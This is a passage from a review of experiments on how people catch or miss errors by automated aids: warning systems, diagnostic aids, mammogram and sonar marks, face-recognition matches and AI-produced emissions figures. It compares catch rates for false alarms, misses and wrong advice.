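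Users depended on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed 81% on average. Unquestioning trust in the aid therefore doesn't seem to explain their errors.

### Reliance and compliance

The psychologist Joachim Meyer separated two ways of depending on a warning system. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review by Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), explains that compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means taking silence as a sign that all is well. On this account, false alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn to check alarms before acting or to ignore them. Misses should reduce reliance, because people learn to keep looking when the system is silent.

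If people's willingness to act on an alarm is independent of their willingness to trust its silence, false alarms should reduce only the first and misses only the second. This would be sensible. If a smoke detector often misses fires but never gives a false alarm, you should still leave the building when it sounds.

Dixon and Wickens looked for this pattern in two experiments with simulated drone flights (*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*). False alarms seemed to damage reliance as well as compliance, but the evidence was statistically weak. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) therefore designed a more sensitive test with many more errors (*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*). In this test, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the reading left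 a safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were each right in 48 of the 80 trials. One aid gave 32 false alarms and no misses, so 56% of its alarms were true and it was always right when it stayed silent. The other missed 32 of the 40 real failures and gave no false alarms, so all of its alarms were true and it was right 56% of the time when it stayed silent. The experimenters told people which kind of error to expect.

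As the theory predicts, people with the miss-prone aid still complied with its alarms, responding in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as people with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). People with the false-alarm-prone aid responded to true alarms slowly, in 1.69 seconds, which the theory also predicts. But contrary to the theory, they also tracked the ball much worse than people with the perfect aid, even in trials where the aid stayed silent. They were apparently watching the gauge when they had no need to.

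These results concern how an aid's error bias (its leaning towards false alarms or misses) changes people's behaviour overall, including when the aid is right. How often people catch a given error is a separate question, and the same experiment gives figures for that too:

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's errors that people caught | 65% (false alarms) | 95% (misses) |
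| True alarms that people rejected | 7% | 0% |
| Correct silences that people overrode | 8% | 18% |

People whose aid was prone to false alarms distrusted its alarms and so responded to all of them more slowly, but the false ones still misled them. When nothing was wrong, they reported a failure 35% of the time if the aid raised an alarm and 8% of the time if it was silent.

The 95% catch rate for misses is just as easy to misread. The aid missed four failures out of five, everyone had been told to expect this, and the screen showed after each trial whether the person had been right. Under those conditions, people were practically doing the job themselves. They also overrode the aid 18% of the time when it was correctly silent, and the catch rate does not include those errors.

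The two catch rates don't show how well people would catch errors from an aid that makes both kinds. Each rate comes from a separate group of seven or eight people who prepared for only one kind. Someone who has to watch for both false alarms and failures to alarm might catch fewer of each.

### Why the tests of the theory disagree

Dixon and colleagues suggest that because false alarms are so noticeable, they may lead people to conclude that the aid is generally bad, without distinguishing between kinds of error. A false alarm interrupts people, and they can see at once that it was wrong, whereas they may never learn of a miss.

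In later experiments that made the two errors equally noticeable, Stephen Rice and Jason McCarley found that people still used an aid prone to false alarms less than one prone to misses. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to reproduce that finding in a simulated baggage-screening task. They also used a points system to make participants more or less willing to report a target, and tested whether people prefer an aid that shares their bias.

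People reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one, whichever response the points system favored. This is consistent with lower compliance with a false-alarm-prone aid. But neither speed nor accuracy provided evidence that false alarms are generally more harmful than misses, and a match between the aid's bias and the person's didn't explain the results.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between simulated drones. When the errors were equally noticeable, trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid was prone to misses or to false alarms. People still complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's theory predicts.

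This conflicts less with the gauge experiment than it seems to. People in that experiment also accepted more true alarms from the miss-prone aid (100%, against 93% from the false-alarm-prone aid) and more correct silences from the false-alarm-prone aid (92% against 82%). The evidence that false alarms also hurt reliance came from a different measure, how well people tracked the ball, and from a comparison with a perfect aid. Someone may spend several seconds checking an aid's silence before agreeing with it, and a study that records only agreement would miss that time.

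The theory therefore predicts well which aid people will comply with or rely on more, but its claim that each kind of error affects only one of these behaviours is less well supported. The evidence against that claim is limited, since it comes from small groups working with aids that were wrong 40% of the time. How noticeable the errors are probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. It can't explain all of it, because the baggage experiment did not find a general difference that Rice and McCarley had found with matched errors.

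### Why people follow wrong advice

An alarm indicates only that something is wrong. Many aids also diagnose the problem, and people can then make a commission error by accepting a wrong diagnosis. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to find and repair faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the others each had one of three aids. The first diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student agreed.

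Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over three blocks of work and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had told them to check. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. The share who accepted it ranged from 36% to 50% across the three aids, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

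Of the 18 students who missed the error, seven did not check the aid's diagnosis. The other 11 opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but spent less time on each one than the students who caught the error. The students who caught it had worked at the same pace as these 11 while the aid was right, but slowed down when the readings contradicted it.

Opening the evidence and then following the aid anyway could mean either of two things. A person might understand the contradiction and decide to trust the aid, or might look at the readings without taking them in. To tell these apart, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Eleven had accepted it:

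| Cause of the commission error | Students |
|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | 6 |
| Looking without seeing: opened all the readings but couldn't report them correctly | 4 |
| Discounting: knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students who looked at the nitrogen flow reading but did not register it said that the flow had been normal, although the reading was much too low. Poor memory probably doesn't explain this, because only four of the 77 students who caught the error had trouble recalling the readings. Still, eleven cases are too few to show how common each cause is.

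Mosier, Skitka and Heers found similar mistakes among pilots in a flight simulator. When explaining their decisions, the pilots sometimes "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers may have done something like this with the GPS screen, which they used every hour without registering the two warnings on it.

The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. Software that forces reviewers to open the evidence before they approve an output could reduce incomplete checking, but it would not help the 11 students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues who opened everything. An employer who judged reviewers by their clicks would rate those students as thorough.

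Telling people that they are accountable may not help much either. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this came from an after-the-fact analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Seeing an aid fail seems to work better than being warned that it can. Reichenbach and colleagues warned all 88 students that the aid was imperfect and told them always to check it. For half of the students, the aid also gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't seen it fail (20.4%). The number of correct diagnoses in between (five or 20) made no significant difference.

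Students' stated trust fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered, but they went on checking. They opened an average of 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who hadn't seen a failure. A survey of how much reviewers trust a system could therefore miss a lasting change in how they use it.

Earlier experiments with the same simulated life-support system found that between 21% and 75% of people followed a wrong diagnosis. With the 4.5% here, the catch rate for one kind of error has ranged from 25% to about 95% on versions of one simulator. A catch rate also depends on what the reviewers have experienced and how much work a check takes, so separating commission errors from omission errors is not enough to make it transferable. Even while the aid was reliable, the students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues made 98% of the necessary checks for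 the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex.

### Automation that stops and automation that is wrong

An aid can also fail by giving no help at all. Manzey and colleagues switched their aids off for the final block, so the students had to diagnose six faults by themselves. Their share of correct diagnoses didn't differ significantly from the 81% to 86% in the first block, before they had used an aid. By contrast, only 57% of the students had caught the aid's wrong diagnosis. Losing the aid seemed to harm only the group whose aid had carried out the repairs. They became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range, while the other two groups improved, but Manzey and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

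The comparison is uneven, because it sets six faults against one and the students knew that the aid was off. That knowledge probably explains much of the result. If an aid stops working without notice, people can't distinguish its silence from a sign that all is well, and the failure becomes a miss. Skitka's students, who got no notice when the aid failed to announce an event, responded to 59% of such events. They did even worse when the aid gave wrong instructions, resisting only 35% of them. Participants in the gauge experiment also caught more misses (95%) than false alarms (65%), although they expected their aid to make errors.

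In these experiments, people could see the gauges or readings whether or not the aid raised an alarm. Under those conditions, wrong advice seems harder to catch than a missed alarm, and a failure seems easiest to handle when the aid announces that it has stopped working. For a reviewer who sees only flagged cases, missed alarms would be harder to catch than wrong advice, because the reviewer never sees the cases the aid missed.

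The *Royal Majesty*'s crew would have found the receiver's failure easier to notice if the receiver had stopped sending positions. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, told the NTSB that the autopilot would then have switched to its own estimate of the ship's position and highlighted the change on all its displays and the radar screens. But the receiver had a fallback mode to cover gaps in the satellite signal, so it kept sending positions, and the displays looked normal.

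## Laboratory studies of image search and face matching

In experiments with pictures, people tend to catch false alarms much more often than missed targets. A person checking an X-ray or a sonar scan doesn't know where a missed target would be, or whether there is one. In the experiments with gauges and cockpit displays, by contrast, people caught missed alarms more often than false alarms or wrong instructions. They knew where to look, because each gauge stayed in one place.

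*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments using a classic search task. Each picture contained ten grey letters on a cloudy background. The target was a T, turned in any of four directions, with its crossbar exactly centred. The other letters had an off-centre crossbar, which made them look more like an L. Participants saw 120 pictures, 72 of them with a T, and answered "present" or "absent" for each. They worked online for $2 and never learned whether their answers were right.

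In the first experiment, 37 people searched without help. They found about 74% of the Ts and answered correctly for 80% of all pictures. In the other four experiments, a blue box surrounded the letter that a machine-learning system had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to set the rate of each kind of error and to make sure that the pictures with errors were no harder than the rest.

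The boxes could be wrong in three ways. A false alarm was a box around an L in a picture without a T, and a miss was a picture with a T but no box. A miscue, as in the baggage experiment, was a box around an L in a picture that had a T elsewhere. The researchers told all the participants that the boxes might not always be right and showed them an example of a miscue.

### Checking a box and searching a picture

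In the second experiment, 208 people worked in six groups, whose boxes were right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the pictures. False alarms, misses and miscues each made up a third of the errors. Three of the groups did as follows:

| System's accuracy | False alarms caught | Misses caught | Correct answers on all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% | 91% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% | 93% |
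| 90% | 89% | 52% | 96% |

People whose system was right only half the time also caught nearly every false alarm. Those whose system was 95% accurate caught significantly fewer, although each one was just as easy to check. At every level of accuracy, people caught fewer than 70% of the system's misses. People who worked without any boxes had found 74% of the Ts, so the lack of a box seems to have made people less likely to find a T.

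Part of the difference between the two kinds of error is that misses took more work to find. In the 80% group, 72 pictures had a box, so a person could catch all eight false alarms by checking 72 letters. The eight missed Ts were spread over the 48 pictures without a box, which held 480 letters, and nothing in those pictures showed which ones needed a longer search.

Response times in the third experiment suggest that people also failed to catch false alarms and misses for different reasons. Wrong answers to false alarms came faster than right ones, so the people who gave them had probably not checked the letter in the box. With misses, right and wrong answers took about the same time, so many of the people who answered wrongly had apparently searched the picture and not found the T. Making people look at every box would therefore probably help more with false alarms than with misses.

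People's performance was also related to how accurate they thought the system was. In the group whose boxes were right half the time, those who overestimated the system's accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the pictures with errors. Those who estimated it correctly got 85% right, and most of the difference came from misses and miscues. Overconfidence in the system may have led people to search less, or noticing few errors may have led them to conclude that there were few.

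Even these poor boxes seemed to help overall, since people who saw them answered 87% of all pictures correctly, against 80% for people without boxes. However, the two groups came from different pools of workers. More than a third of the people in the first experiment had clicked at random. Matzen and colleagues excluded them from the analysis, and for the second experiment recruited only workers with a record of high-quality work. There weren't enough of these workers for the remaining experiments, so those used the ordinary pool again.

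### Changing the mix of errors

The third experiment, with 587 participants, set the system's accuracy at 70%, 80% or 90% and varied which errors it made. For some participants, the system made only one kind of error. When it made only false alarms, they caught 78% of them at 70% accuracy, 74% at 80% and 64% at 90%. When it made only misses, they caught 48%, 43% and 37% at the same accuracy levels. The people who caught 95% of misses in the gauge experiment had feedback after every trial.

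Other groups had both false alarms and misses in different proportions. At 90% accuracy, the mix made a large difference:

| Errors in the 120 pictures | False alarms caught | Misses caught | Pooled catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 false alarms, 4 misses | 89% | 44% | 74% |
| 6 false alarms, 6 misses | 62% | 36% | 49% |
| 4 false alarms, 8 misses | 50% | 26% | 34% |

The pooled rate fell by 40 percentage points between the first row and the last. If people had kept catching 89% of false alarms and 44% of misses, the new mix of errors alone would have lowered it by only 15 points, to 59%. The other 25 points came from lower catch rates for both kinds of error. Because the mix can change the catch rates themselves, researchers can't reliably use separate rates measured under one mix to calculate the pooled rate for another.

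Matzen and colleagues think false alarms, being easier to notice, reminded people that the system made errors. When false alarms made up more of the errors, people took longer to answer, including on pictures with misses. This fits the earlier finding that students who had seen an aid fail kept checking it.

The evidence for this effect is still limited. Each group had about 30 people, who saw as few as four errors of a given kind. At 90% accuracy, the mix of false alarms and misses had a statistically significant effect on the catch rate for false alarms but not for misses. At 70% accuracy, the catch rate for both kinds combined was 53% or 54% whatever the mix, and at 80% it was lowest when the two kinds were equally common. The mix may matter most when errors are rare and people have few other reminders to check.

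A person could get a miscue right by luck. The picture did contain a T, so someone who trusted the box around the L would correctly answer "present". People whose system made only miscues did significantly better on them than others did on misses. But at 90% accuracy their right answers came faster than their wrong ones, which suggests that some of them had accepted the box without checking it. A careful person who rejected the box, searched for the real T and failed to find it would answer "absent" and be wrong. Careless reviewers can therefore score better than careful ones on this kind of error when the test asks only for a yes-or-no answer.

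Because people caught false alarms more easily, Matzen and colleagues suggest that designers could let a system mark possible targets even when its confidence is low. This would turn some misses into correct alarms but also produce more false alarms. They add that false alarms also do harm, as the gauge experiment showed, so the right balance will differ between tasks.

### What instructions changed

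In the last two experiments, 603 people saw the same sets of pictures that the 70%, 80% and 90% groups had seen in the second experiment. The only addition was a final screen of instructions. In the fourth experiment it told them which pictures mattered most, and in the fifth it also told them which errors to watch for. These are the average catch rates across the three levels of accuracy:

| Final instruction | False alarms caught | Misses caught |
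|---|---|---|
| Classify all pictures correctly | 43% | 26% |
| Pictures with a T matter most | 49% | 31% |
| Pictures without a T matter most | 57% | 42% |
| Watch for any error by the system | 59% | 37% |
| Watch for false alarms | 47% | 29% |
| Watch for misses | 43% | 31% |

A general warning to watch for errors significantly raised the catch rates for both misses and false alarms, compared with a request to classify everything correctly. Warnings about one kind of error did not help people catch that kind. People warned about misses caught 31% of them, which was no better than the rate among people warned about false alarms.

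People caught the most misses when the researchers told them that pictures without a T mattered most. They seem to have taken this to mean pictures without a box and searched those more thoroughly, and some of those pictures contained a T. If so, telling reviewers which cases to search may work better than naming the error to find. But the result comes from one experiment, and the researchers were unsure beforehand how people would interpret the instruction.

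The choice of participants made a bigger difference than any instruction. On the same pictures, the selected workers in the second experiment caught an average of 93% of false alarms and 62% of misses, while the ordinary workers whose only task was to classify everything correctly caught 43% and 26%.

An average can also hide large differences between people. In one group of ordinary workers, the mean catch rate for false alarms was 41%, with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is about 49 points, so nearly everyone must have caught either almost all of the 12 false alarms or almost none.

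The rule for excluding careless participants probably contributed to the low figures. Matzen and colleagues removed anyone who answered fewer than 60% of the pictures correctly. Without boxes, a person could reach 60% only by searching or by answering "present" nearly every time. With boxes that were 90% accurate, someone who followed every box would be right at least 90% of the time without searching, and would stay in the analysis. The later experiments may therefore include many people who made no real attempt to check. Matzen and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had little reason to try hard, and the second experiment is probably a better guide to reviewers who do try hard.

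### Marks on mammograms and sonar images

Targets were rarer in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) than in the letter task, where most pictures contained one. Students with no medical background learned to recognise a cancerous mass and then searched 1,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) in each part of the experiment. Kunar had edited a mass into 100 of them. A red box marked the mass in 60 of these and healthy tissue instead in 20, while the other 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box.

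Students missed the most cancers when there was no box, fewer when the box was in the wrong place, and the fewest when it was in the right place. Kunar tried three ways of presenting the boxes to see whether these results could be improved: with the mammogram, always after the student's first answer, or after the first answer only if the student asked for them.

When students could choose whether to see the boxes, they asked for them on only 34% of the mammograms. They missed more cancers overall than when the boxes appeared from the start (32% against 26%), but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). In a second experiment, students who always saw the boxes after giving a first answer missed 21% of cancers, against 29% when the boxes appeared from the start, without raising more false alarms. Kunar recommends that clinics show the boxes after a first answer by default.

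The benefit came entirely from mammograms with a box in the wrong place. Students did slightly worse when the box was right, missing 11% of those cancers compared with 6%. The difference for unmarked cancers was not significant in either experiment, although with about 20 students and 20 such images per student, a small difference could have gone undetected. A change in presentation that helps when a box is misplaced may therefore not help when the system leaves a cancer unmarked.

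Kunar suggests that students who saw a box after their first answer assumed that the tool had found something they had missed. They gave their second answer in about half a second, so they probably did not search again. If so, some of them changed their answer to "present" because of a box on healthy tissue, which counted as finding the cancer. But the boxes on healthy mammograms led to no more false alarms than before, which counts against this explanation. It seems at least as likely that students found more of these cancers on their first look, when no box was drawing their eyes elsewhere. Kunar notes that asking people to click on the cancer would remove the ambiguity.

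An argument against showing marks later comes from an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, which Kunar discusses. People who expected to see marks afterwards looked at less of the image on their first search, perhaps because they relied on the marks to catch what they missed. This didn't outweigh the benefit in Kunar's experiment, but the participants were students in a two-hour test, and habits could change over months of routine work.

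An operator can often adjust a detector to give more false alarms and fewer misses. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested such a change with 70 people who looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a mine. The detector was right on 83 of 100 images at both settings, but it gave 6 false alarms and 11 misses at one setting and 12 false alarms and 5 misses at the other. The researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use.

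People who didn't know the aid's setting were more inclined to report a mine when the aid gave more false alarms, while those who knew it showed no significant change. Uninformed people may become less critical of alarms, but the change could have a simpler cause. The aid marked 45 images in 100 at the first setting and 57 at the second, so someone who treated every alarm the same way would still report more mines at the second. Distinguishing these explanations would require separate catch rates for false alarms and misses, but Knocton and colleagues report only overall sensitivity and bias.

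The results show that a detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. With the aid at its two settings, participants were right on 81% and 82% of images, about as often as the aid alone. In a later block without the aid, after some practice, they were right on 84%, and their sensitivity was significantly higher than with the aid at its high-alarm setting.

These participants were mostly students, and trained operators may respond differently. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 active-duty military personnel who stayed awake for 24 hours and searched sonar data with possible targets marked automatically. Their detection accuracy remained stable, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. An organisation that sends only low-confidence answers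 to a second person could therefore let through more errors at the end of a long shift, even if the first person's accuracy hadn't changed.

### False matches that algorithms actually make

In Matzen's and Kunar's studies, researchers placed the errors at random. A system's own errors are less random and may fall on cases that people also find hard. Face recognition is a good place to study this overlap. An algorithm compares two photographs, gives them a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A false match, the equivalent of a false alarm, happens when two different people look similar enough for their photographs to score above the threshold.

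In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) collected false matches from four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. They chose pairs whose scores fell between adjacent thresholds, which gave three intervals of increasing strictness. This made the algorithms comparable even though each scored similarity on its own scale.

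After removing twins, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each interval. They also took three true matches with low scores that were still above the strictest threshold. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, from certain that the photographs showed different people to certain that they showed the same person. The photographs were clear and taken from the front. The volunteers had no time limit and didn't see the algorithm's result. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different" in their analysis.

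| Interval (rate of false matches at its two thresholds) | False matches wrongly accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Reviewers therefore caught about 91% of the false matches in the lowest interval and 79% in the highest. (The 10% in the middle row was calculated from its d′ and c.) The pairs in the highest interval were also harder than those in a standard face-matching test, for which Edakoth and colleagues quote a d′ of 1.64 to 1.75. The type of error and the task were the same throughout, but the catch rate depended on how strict a threshold the pair had passed.

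In this table, a positive c means that reviewers leaned towards "different". Edakoth and colleagues interpret the fall in c as a weaker leaning, but reviewers probably kept to one standard and the pairs in the highest interval looked more alike. The false matches came in random order, so reviewers had no way of knowing the interval and adopting a different standard for each. The calculation also uses the same acceptance rate for true matches in every row, so any increase in accepted false matches lowers c by half as much as it lowers d′. In the table, c fell by 0.28 and d′ by 0.57.

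A stricter threshold lets far fewer false matches past both the algorithm and the reviewer, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Out of a million comparisons between different people, a threshold with a false-match rate of one in 1,000 lets through 1,000 pairs. About 900 of them are in the lowest interval, 90 in the middle one and 9 in the highest. At the catch rates above, reviewers would miss roughly 88. With a threshold of one in 100,000, only the 9 in the highest interval remain, and reviewers would miss about 2. Both totals leave out the one pair in a million that exceeds even the strictest threshold.

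Edakoth and colleagues are right, however, that an organisation can't assume a catch rate measured in one setting will hold in another. This matters most where a system compares one photograph with a very large database, as in some police searches. With so many comparisons, even a strict threshold may let through false matches, and these are the hardest for reviewers to catch.

Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others. The reported values of d′ and c imply these catch rates:

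| Algorithm | Lowest interval | Middle interval | Highest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 90% | 84% |
| B | 93% | 89% | 76% |
| C | 89% | 89% | 71% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 83% |

In the highest interval, reviewers wrongly accepted significantly more false matches from B and C than from A and D. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors, as well as how often it makes them. This is reasonable advice, and Strigini and colleagues made the same argument about people and machines that fail on different cases. But each figure in the table rests on only three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each pair, so there is little doubt about how hard those pairs are. Another three pairs from the same algorithm might be easier or harder, which could change the ranking.

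### Rejected true matches

The same reviewers accepted 67% of the true matches. They rejected the rest or were unsure, which in practice would lead to wrongful overrides or further checks. If 1,000 reported matches included 10 false ones from the highest interval, these reviewers would catch about 8 of the false matches and fail to accept about 330 true ones. The figure of 330 is probably too high for everyday use, because the experiment used the lowest-scoring true matches that passed the strictest threshold, and ordinary ones should be easier to recognise.

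Nine of the 12 pairs in the experiment showed different people, which Edakoth and colleagues say could have made reviewers more inclined to answer "different". That would raise the catch rate for false matches and lower the acceptance of true ones. At a border or a bank, nearly all pairs show the same person, which would make reviewers more inclined to answer "same". *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when these made up half of the total, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. The catch rates of 79% and 91% could therefore be higher than untrained staff who rarely see a false match would achieve, although trained examiners would probably do better than these volunteers.

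### When reviewers see the algorithm's verdict

Reviewers at work usually know that the algorithm has reported a match. To measure the effect of that knowledge, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave volunteers 12 pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another person. The researchers assigned the labels so that each pair had the right label for half of these volunteers and the wrong one for the other half. They analysed the answers of 343 people:

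| Label on the pair | Different people judged "same" | Same person judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

When a pair was wrongly labelled a match, people caught the error 75% of the time, compared with 81% correct answers for the same pairs without a label. When a pair was wrongly labelled as different people (a miss), they caught the error 66% of the time, compared with 70% correct answers without a label. People caught false matches more often than misses, but there was a similar gap in accuracy between the two kinds of pair without labels.

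The labels mainly changed people's criterion. Their c was 0.05 for pairs labelled "same person" and 0.27 for pairs labelled "different people", so the first label made them readier to accept a match. Their d′ was 1.24 and 1.38, a difference within the margin of error. Fysh and Bindemann had earlier suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces, which should have reduced d′. Howard and colleagues concluded that people looked just as carefully but needed less evidence to agree with the label. The experiment didn't measure d′ precisely enough to rule out a small loss of attention.

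Whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person made no difference, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than distrusted computers' ability (8%). As in the experiments on diagnosis, stated trust predicted behaviour poorly.

The effect of the labels looks modest, but the experiment may understate it. The labels were right only half the time, and people may have noticed that they were unhelpful. A real algorithm with a good record could have more influence. The difficulty of the faces also matters. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people gave an algorithm's decision more weight when masks made the faces harder to match. The false matches from strict thresholds are also hard, and Edakoth's reviewers judged them without seeing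 an algorithm's decision. If a "same person" label affected those reviewers as much as it affected Howard's volunteers, their catch rate in the highest interval would fall from 79% to about 73%. This rough estimate combines two different groups and sets of faces, and the true effect could well be larger.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people a more accurate aid. Each person saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, gave an answer, saw the aid's verdict and then answered again. The aid was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the researchers told everyone this. Its verdicts made people more accurate overall, especially when they had seen the faces for only 2 seconds. But when the verdict was wrong, people became less accurate than they had been on their own, at all three viewing times.

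Some people had the right answer and gave it up, perhaps with good reason. The faces had disappeared by the time the verdict came, so nobody could look again, and a person who is right about 75% of the time should usually defer to an aid that is right 92% of the time. The experiment is therefore a fair model of an officer who must decide from a brief glance, but not of a reviewer who can go back to the photographs. It also included only six wrong verdicts, two for each length of time.

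Hua and colleagues produced those errors by reversing a real algorithm's decisions on pairs close to its threshold. This is more realistic than choosing pairs at random, because faces that are hard for algorithms tend to be hard for people too. Mueller and colleagues describe work by Carragher and Hancock in which people's accuracy on a pair was correlated with the algorithm's similarity score. A test that places errors at random will therefore tend to overstate how many real errors people catch.

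People may also reject correct verdicts, even from an excellent algorithm. Mueller and colleagues used 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of them mismatched, and an algorithm that was right about every pair. They told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in similar tests. Anyone who always followed it would have had a perfect score, but no participant got one. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw only the verdict or a similarity score, which indicates how close a pair is to the threshold. With only the verdict, however, they leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. This algorithm made no false matches, but with one that did, the same leaning would lead people to catch fewer of them.

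## Experiments on reviewing AI-produced data, grades, medical advice and code

Unlike people comparing two photographs of faces, who have all the evidence on the screen, reviewers of AI-produced data, advice and code often have to look for the evidence and may not know enough to recognise it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.

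The researchers wrote the statements themselves and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made in the same task. Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers used the first three to test the effect of early impressions, so the results come from the other seven. Of those, four had a wrong figure and three had a correct one.

| Figure on the screen | People who judged it correctly |
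|---|---|
| Wrong: a misspelt number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| Wrong: a real number from the table, but for another year or scope | about 77% |
| Wrong: a number that doesn't meet the definitions | 31% |
| Right, but recognising this takes accounting knowledge | 21% |

People could catch a misspelt number by noticing that it isn't in the table. A number from the wrong year is in the table, so someone who checks only whether the number appears there may miss the error. This could explain the small difference between the first two rows.

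The third kind of error was much harder to catch. Most people accepted a figure that broke the rules, even though they had the source in front of them and the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The rules required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes.

The figure in the last row came from a table by the technology company BlackBerry. To see that it was right, people had to know that Scope 2 emissions can be calculated in two ways, based on either the local electricity grid or the electricity the company has contracted to buy. Lack of knowledge led people to accept a wrong figure in one case and reject a right one in the other, so telling them to be more suspicious would probably have helped in the first case and hurt in the second.

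The rates in the table and the overall accuracy of about 67% imply that people accepted the other two correct figures about 90% of the time. The wrongful-override rate was therefore roughly 10% for ordinary figures and 79% for BlackBerry's. A single average wrongful-override rate would hide this difference, just as a single catch rate can hide differences between kinds of error.

Only four of the scored figures were wrong, and Beck and colleagues used four kinds of error (counting wrong years and wrong scopes separately), so the result for each kind probably rests on one table. They name BlackBerry and the airline JetBlue as the two tables with notably low accuracy, which suggests that the 31% comes from JetBlue's table alone. The large number of participants makes that percentage precise, but another error of the same kind could be much easier or harder to catch.

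The four catch rates average 67%, but this figure could fall towards 31% if a better system stopped misreading numbers and still misapplied definitions.

### Effort and attitudes

Half of the workers had to type in the correct number whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They objected less often than the others, so they missed more errors but overrode fewer correct figures. The abstract of the journal version of *Bias in the Loop*, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, stresses the missed errors. But the workers who had to type in corrections were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%, and about as accurate as the others in an analysis that adjusted for differences between the workers.

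The extra work seems mainly to have made people more inclined to accept, which in signal detection terms is a shift in criterion. BlackBerry's figure complicates the result because it accounts for roughly four in five of the wrongful overrides. Some people may have accepted that figure just to avoid working out an alternative, and the experiment would have counted them as right.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those marked as wrong. The first group would then have no reason to accept a doubtful figure to avoid correcting it. The researchers didn't test this arrangement.

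A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity.

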